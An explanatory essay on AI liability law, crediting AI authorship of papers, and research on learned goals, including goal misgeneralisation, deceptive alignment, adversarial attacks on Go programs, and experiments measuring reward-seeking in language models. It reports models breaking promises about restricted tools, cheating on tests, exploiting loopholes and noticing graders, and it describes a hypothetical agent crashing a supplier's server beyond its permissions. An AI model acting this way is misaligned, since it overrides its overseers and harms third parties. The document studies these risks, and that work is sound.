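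The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that US copyright law also requires a human author. Thaler had tried to register a picture with another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, listed as its only author. Many of the statute's rules would make no sense for a machine. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, and the author's heirs may inherit certain rights.

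The court did not exclude work that people make with AI. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not normally give a user enough control over the output to count as its author. People can still protect what they add themselves, including creative changes to the output or an original selection and arrangement of it. What an artist owns can therefore depend on a record of their changes and selections as well as their prompts.

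### Chatbots and products that keep learning

Liability law has depended much less on whether an output was the machine's own. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel.

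In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since Moffatt had no way to sue the chatbot and no reason to trust one page of the website less than another.

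The European Union deals with learning systems more explicitly. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for injury, and for some kinds of damage to property and data, caused by a defect in its product. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. Judges deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

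That comes close to rejecting Matthias's argument by statute. Still, the directive has large gaps. Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose servers an agent has wrecked must rely on other laws. Moffatt could not have used it either, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It also does not help people harmed by a system that its developer is still testing and has not put on the market. Member states may let manufacturers escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In countries that keep this defence, the limits of foresight still matter, but they are judged by what anyone could have known rather than by what the developer knew.

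The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents, some during testing, have revived calls for a replacement. One difficulty is deciding how to divide responsibility among the many companies involved in making and using a system.

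### American proposals on agents that act unasked

American legislators have been responding to the same incidents. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes her complaint that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Jacobs and her co-sponsors propose the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which would introduce civil penalties for companies that break its safety rules and give the government emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

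Penalties go to the government, but the draft would also help victims. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, the fact that nobody had told the model to act would be part of the case against the developer. A finding that the strategy was the model's own would in effect create liability, whereas Matthias thought such a finding would remove it.

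Much would depend on whose intentions count. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out a rival's prices, and the agent breaks into the rival's computers. The developer did not intend the break-in, and the user may not have intended it either. If the user had asked for the break-in, the user would have intended it but the developer would not. Investigators would need the prompts and logs to tell these cases apart. A rule that rewards developers for blaming users would therefore also need to stop them from withholding the logs.

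The draft had one Republican sponsor in early December 2026, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a narrower draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan group of senators who want both makers and users to face civil and criminal liability. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

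That argument works well for civil liability, since a company that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them even if nobody was at fault. But criminal punishment for a serious offence normally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, so a prosecutor would have to show what particular people knew about the model's tendencies before the attack.

### Who signs the paper

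Authorship assigns both credit and accountability, and AI developers have begun to disagree about who or what should be listed as an author. The older practice is to list only people. In the 2000s, the robot scientist Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in a laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through such experiments, but the papers reporting its work listed only its human developers as authors.

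Feng and colleagues followed this practice for Aletheia, even where a human who contributed as much would have been listed as an author, because they believe only humans can be accountable for a paper. This looks odd for the eigenweights paper, which has a person as its sole author although Aletheia generated all of the mathematics. The separate autonomy rating and interaction card make up for this by showing where the mathematics came from.

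Anthropic, by contrast, published a December 2026 paper on the invariant subspace problem that is signed by Claude. In August, it had published "Claude's paper" on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, listing its own informal note separately, and it later posted a version that Claude had revised. The company does not do this for every result. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) presented another result as the work of an Anthropic mathematician with Claude's help.

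Claude's signature gives readers true information that a list of human names would hide. If Go Check Yourself's account of the work is right, presenting Anthropic's researchers as the discoverers would give them too much credit. The August revision also shows that a model can carry out some of an author's duties.

But a model can't carry out all of an author's responsibilities. Suppose a reader finds that the central lemma in Claude's paper came from an uncited thesis. Claude could correct the text, but it could not lose its reputation or its job, and Anthropic may have replaced the model by then. Juhász notes that people also sometimes forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover the idea. Other mathematicians can confront a colleague who does this, and the colleague has reason to be more careful next time. With Claude's paper, they would have to confront Anthropic, whose staff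 decided to publish it.

Human signatures also have a weakness, because the person who signs may have neither directed nor checked the work. Lu and colleagues observe that medical journal editors refuse to accept AI tools as authors because the tools cannot be accountable. That leaves the person who ran the system accountable. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguish people who only supplied the idea, people who reviewed the output and accept responsibility for its quality, people who directed the system as it worked, and people who verified everything. They would judge the quality of the knowledge separately from the human contribution.

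A journal could adopt the useful part of this without a new grading system. In 1997 Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed replacing medical authors with contributors, whose roles the paper would describe, and guarantors, who would be responsible for the whole work. Anthropic's paper could list Claude as the contributor that found the proof, and a named researcher who had checked the argument and its sources could be the guarantor. Readers would then know who found the result and whom to write to about a mistake.

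### What a finding of "its own" changes

In a hypothetical case, a firm asks an agent to speed up its database. The agent invents a better way to store records. It also decides, without anyone suggesting it, to test the method on a supplier's server, which crashes. Investigators find neither idea in the prompt or the earlier literature, and the agent repeatedly produces both when they replay the task.

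Given these findings, investigators assigning blame would look at decisions people made before the crash, asking who gave the agent access to the supplier's server, what the developer's tests had revealed, and whether anyone ignored a warning. The replays strengthen the case against a developer who had seen the same behaviour in testing, because it could have disclosed or corrected a stable tendency. They do not show that the developer knew. After the crash, though, both companies know about the tendency and cannot claim to be surprised if the behaviour recurs. Even if the agent could deserve blame, that would not excuse the companies, any more than Ernie's guilt would excuse the goddess who designed him.

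The supplier should be able to recover its losses without first establishing where the idea came from. The idea's origin matters more when the firm and the developer divide the cost. The firm would bear more of it if a prompt told the agent to use any server it could reach, while the developer would bear more if the tendency appeared under many ordinary prompts.

Credit for the storage method changes the most. The engineer who set the task can take credit for choosing a worthwhile problem and for any checking, and the developer for building a capable model, but neither invented the method. If no person conceived the invention, the firm cannot name an inventor on a US patent application, so it may have to keep the method secret or let competitors use it. The engineer's next employer should ask whether the engineer will still have access to the agent.

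## Predicting goals in new situations

The agent that crashed the supplier's server will probably test its method there again if someone repeats the database task. Its behaviour on a different task is harder to predict, because its actions so far could be explained by wanting a faster database, a good result on whatever test it expects someone to run, or thoroughness for its own sake. All three goals lead it to test on the supplier's server in the database task, but they would lead to different behaviour on a task with nothing to test.

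### Written and learned goals

Here, a goal is *written* if code that people wrote computes it while the system runs and uses it to choose between candidates. It is *learned* if the choice depends on numbers set during training. Search can also be written, like AlphaZero's tree search, or learned, if the network itself works through possibilities.

A reward that developers use only in training does not count as a written goal. It shapes the network, but the finished system does not compute it. An instruction in a prompt does not count either, because training determines how the model responds to it.

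| | Written search | Learned search |
|---|---|---|
| **Written goal** | Evolutionary search. When conditions change, expect whatever raises the written score, including exploits. | A language model that looks for proofs and submits them to a checking program. Expect more failures on unfamiliar problems, but the checker's standard stays the same. |
| **Learned goal** | AlphaZero in mid-game, when its search relies on the network's value estimates. Expect the search to run as before, but towards positions the network may misjudge. | A trained language-model agent. Expect skilful behaviour in pursuit of some goal that fitted its training, which may not be the intended one. |

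AlphaZero belongs in both cells of the left column. Its win condition is written, and the rules score any finished game the search reaches. For unfinished games, the search uses the network's estimate of the result. FunSearch falls between the two cells of the top row because people wrote its loop and evaluator, but a language model writes the variations.

Prediction is easiest in the top left. If NASA's engineers had kept the old score after their satellites changed orbit, the search would have continued improving antennas for the old orbit. In the top right, a written checker determines which results people accept, but not what the model does to get them. For example, an agent could delete somebody's files while finding a valid proof.

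The bottom row is harder, because nobody can read the goal off the code.

### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how trained programs perform on levels they have not seen. Software can generate as many levels as researchers want. In each one, the player starts at the far left and has to get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

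Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places within reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They distinguished this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the wall. This agent still jumped and dodged well but went to the wrong place.

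The designers had specified the reward correctly, giving it only for getting the coin. But in every training level, getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward, so training could not favour one over the other.

Judged by score alone, this can look like partial success. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, but it mostly picked the coin up in passing. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent went past coins that were not in its way. Its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

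More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and the more often they moved it, the less often the agents ran past it. Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

In these experiments, "goal" is only a summary of behaviour. A network that had learned only to run right and jump over obstacles would look the same as one that had learned to head for the wall. Putting the start on the right and the wall on the left would distinguish them, because only the second would run left.

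### Networks that search

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training could produce more than habits of this kind. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in because people designed it well, but the cap is not an optimiser. Their argument has four main steps:

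1. Training looks for a network that scores well. It rewards what the network does, however the network arrives at it.
2. On hard and varied tasks, storing a separate response for every situation takes a lot of capacity. Working out the response by search can be more compact and can cover situations that never came up in training. Training may therefore favour networks that search.
3. A network that searches needs a standard for comparing candidates. Training does not copy the designers' objective into it, and keeps whatever internal standard led to good scores.
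4. Several standards can lead to the same scores in training and to different behaviour elsewhere.

Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people pursue food, sex and status for their own sake, and use contraception. In the most worrying version of the argument, which they call deceptive alignment, a network with a goal other than the intended one understands that it is in training and does what earns reward so that training does not change its goal.

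The paper was theoretical, but some evidence on the second step has since come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so planning ahead helps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network whose developers had written no search for it. They found that the network represents a plan, which predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead and helps cause them. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network also "paces" in circles at the start, which allows more computation before it commits itself, and training rewards this. The team used these findings to get the network to solve much larger puzzles than those it had trained on.

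Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how such a network plans. Certain sets of activations, which they call path channels, each represent one direction. A high number at a square means that the network will push a box there in that direction. The connections between channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and puts negative numbers at obstacles.

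This is good evidence that training can produce something close to search without anyone writing it, though the team calls it only "planning-like", and Hubinger's definition also requires an objective that the network uses to compare candidates. The result doesn't support the worry in the last two steps, since the plans end at the squares where the designers wanted the boxes. Combining the Sokoban and CoinRun experiments would test that worry more directly. Researchers could train a network on puzzles where the marked squares always lie along one wall, then move the squares and see whether the paths still grow backwards from the wall.

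### A sound search with a bad estimate

KataGo is an open-source Go program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program that researchers trained only to beat KataGo. This program lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo's search visited positions 10 million times per move, about 12,500 times the number of steps AlphaZero's search took per move in training. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

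The rules and the win condition had not changed, and the program was searching more than usual, so the problem is most likely in how the network evaluates positions with such a ring. The search favours positions that the network rates highly, and it can detect a wrong rating only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. The attack also works on other programs, so the weakness probably isn't an accident of one training run.

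KataGo's developers tried to fix this by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes what happened next:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after further defensive training | 65,536 | 56% |

Both the program and the attacker changed between the two rows, so the table does not measure the effect of extra search. The defence helped somewhat, because the original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo. But the later attacks only needed to change the shape of the ring or the shapes inside it, and a human player handles such changes easily. The network seems to have learned about the particular rings it had seen rather than rings in general.

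KataGo's losses are a different kind of failure from the CoinRun agent's run to the wall. KataGo loses by the standard its designers wrote into it, and the same search would win with a better estimate of the position. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability. A system with a learned value estimate can thus appear to have a strange goal, such as throwing away a large group of stones, when it has only misjudged the position.

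### Models that aim to please their grader

A language model can learn a goal that no Go program could have, because its training data describes how developers train models. The model can form beliefs about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on such beliefs.

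Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims at its grader's approval and one that does what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what the model believed. They further trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped.

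The researchers could have put the same claims in a prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. They set the grader against a second authority because earlier versions without such a conflict had failed to show whom the model was trying to please. In one, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a coding style required by EU law. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply.

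In the test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The researchers ran the test on two checkpoints, or copies saved during the training of OpenAI's o3 model. The percentages show how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
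|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In terms of odds, the first belief instead of the second made a broken promise about twice as likely at the early checkpoint:

(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.24 / 0.76) ≈ 2.1.

The same calculation for the late checkpoint gives 68. Training had made the model's honesty depend far more on its prediction of what would earn reward.

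The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints' tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the checkpoints' preference for one over the other changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to anyone in authority.

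The researchers tested the method on models whose loyalties they knew. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models favoured. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests showed an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a cheating version of Kimi K2.5 moved much less, which matched its makers' impression that its tendency to cheat was weaker.

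The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an independent researcher applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, and we cannot tell from these two results alone which difference matters.

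Even a large gap doesn't identify the underlying goal. A model might value approval itself, or it might seek approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. These two goals would lead to different behavior once no grader had any power over the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that reward is only one of several targets that fit training well. One model might aim at the reward for the whole task and another at the credit training gives to an individual action. One of the people who examined o3's reasoning, writing in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, rejects the reassuring view that o3 merely sought reward on the current task and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

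### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Biologists have a formula, the Price equation, for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is the level of the trait, *w* is an individual's number of offspring, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The first term represents selection, in which a trait spreads if individuals with more of it leave more offspring. The second term, transmission, covers differences between parents and their offspring.

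*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models, with reward in the role of offspring. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 80% of the time while the rest succeed 60% of the time. If each attempt influences the next version in proportion to its success, the share of attempts with such reasoning becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 12.9%.

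In the paper's test on mathematics problems, the researchers identified features in a model's internal activations and kept the representation of each answer fixed, so that only selection could change how common a feature was. Over 20 training steps, whether a feature became more or less common corresponded to the sign of its initial correlation with reward, though the size of the change varied.

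Selection favors traits that correlate with reward, so a trait can spread without helping to earn it. Running to the right-hand wall in CoinRun is an extreme case, because it always coincided with reward during training.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a million training attempts are split evenly across ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has up to 100,000 attempts in which to improve, compared with up to 100 if there are 10,000 kinds. The habit of working out what the grader checks can improve on all million attempts in either case.

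*Physics of RL*, a blog post with an earlier and simpler model, gives the conditions for this. In each attempt, the system either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill. Both approaches improve with use, and gains on one task carry over to similar ones. On a single task, reasoning about reward wins out only if it starts out more successful or improves faster. Across many tasks, it can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided it is an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. The rarer it is at first, the more tasks this takes. The post's author warns against taking the details seriously. One reader replied that drives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to find and learn. Another pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks without being reward-seeking. So does reading the user's request carefully,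 and training should favour that too.

The prediction is compatible with CoinRun, where variety solved the problem, because variety eliminates only those goals that sometimes lose reward in training. Once the designers move the coin around, an agent that runs to the wall loses reward, but an agent that seeks the coin or the reward itself does not. Greater variety can therefore remove accidental goals and still leave two that earn the same reward in training: doing what the designers intended and doing whatever the grader rewards.

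### From a new strategy to a goal

A system that finds a strategy nobody thought of can still be pursuing the objective its designers gave it. In evolutionary search, the robot that walked on its elbows and the creatures that fell over for speed did exactly what the written score rewarded. Sokoban pacing, a learned behavior, looks pointless to an observer but is also what training rewarded. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models trained in four games with deliberate loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to, and their new strategies served the flawed objective.

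A familiar strategy can serve a learned goal just as easily. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward-hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking. A well-known program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward and so could not seek it. A model can also seek reward without reward-hacking. For example, a model that could write code to fake its test results might reason that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem properly instead. Its code would look ordinary, and the difference would show only when the model believed that no grader would notice.

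Whether a programmer-written search or a neural network found the strategy is a better guide to the system's goal, but still an unreliable one. The goal to expect comes from the part that selects among candidates, which may not be the part that proposed them. In FunSearch, the language model proposed new ideas, but a programmer-written evaluator decided which ones survived, so the evaluator's score is the best guide to what the system will produce next. In KataGo, the search is programmer-written, but it depends on a learned estimate when it does not reach the end of the game.

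A language-model agent usually uses the same network to propose plans and approve them, with no separately programmed evaluator. For example, the network that proposes testing on a supplier's server also decides whether to go ahead.

### Experiments that separate the goals

Researchers can distinguish a system's written goal from its learned one by changing the objective without retraining the network. Suppose they reverse AlphaZero's win condition, so that being checkmated counts as a victory. The search applies the new rule only where it reaches the end of a game. Elsewhere it relies on estimates the network learned under the old rule. AlphaZero would probably build up a strong attack as usual, then avoid delivering checkmate once it came within reach of the search. The point where its play changed would show where the written goal takes over from the learned one.

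With an agent, the equivalent is to change the goal in the prompt or the score that its scaffold reports. If the agent's behaviour does not change, the goal probably came from training. If it does change, the result is ambiguous, because a model that serves its user and a model that serves its grader would both follow the new score. Telling the two apart takes an experiment like Højmark and colleagues', which puts the user and the grader in conflict.

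| Change | Keep fixed | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| The written objective | Network, search and environment | A goal the code applies at run time from one stored in the network |
| The environment, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin | Network | Goals that coincided in training |
| Beliefs about who wants what | Prompt and task | Serving the user from pleasing the grader |
| The network | Objective and scaffold | A tendency of one model from an effect of the set-up |
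| One internal representation | Prompt and task | Information the network uses from information it merely contains |

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives an example of changing the network. The researchers assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, trained models on some of the exploits, and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models became much more likely to use exploits they had not been trained on. Qwen 3 models got significantly better at using them only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat. The same exploit can therefore be a narrow trick in one model and part of a general tendency in another, and a reader could not tell which from a transcript of a single cheat.

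For the last row, Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model had been using that representation.

Investigators of the crashed server could combine several of these changes. They might give the agent a database task in which it can reach the supplier's server but would learn nothing useful by testing it. An agent that cares about speed should then leave the server alone. They could also change what the agent believes its grader checks, and see whether it stops running tests on other people's machines. They should run these experiments in a closed network with no real supplier connected.

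A capable model may realise what such tests are for. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, a model sides with users on the grounds that graders will reward this, so the test would count a reward-seeker as loyal to users. Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of these cases. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic looked at activations instead and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one.
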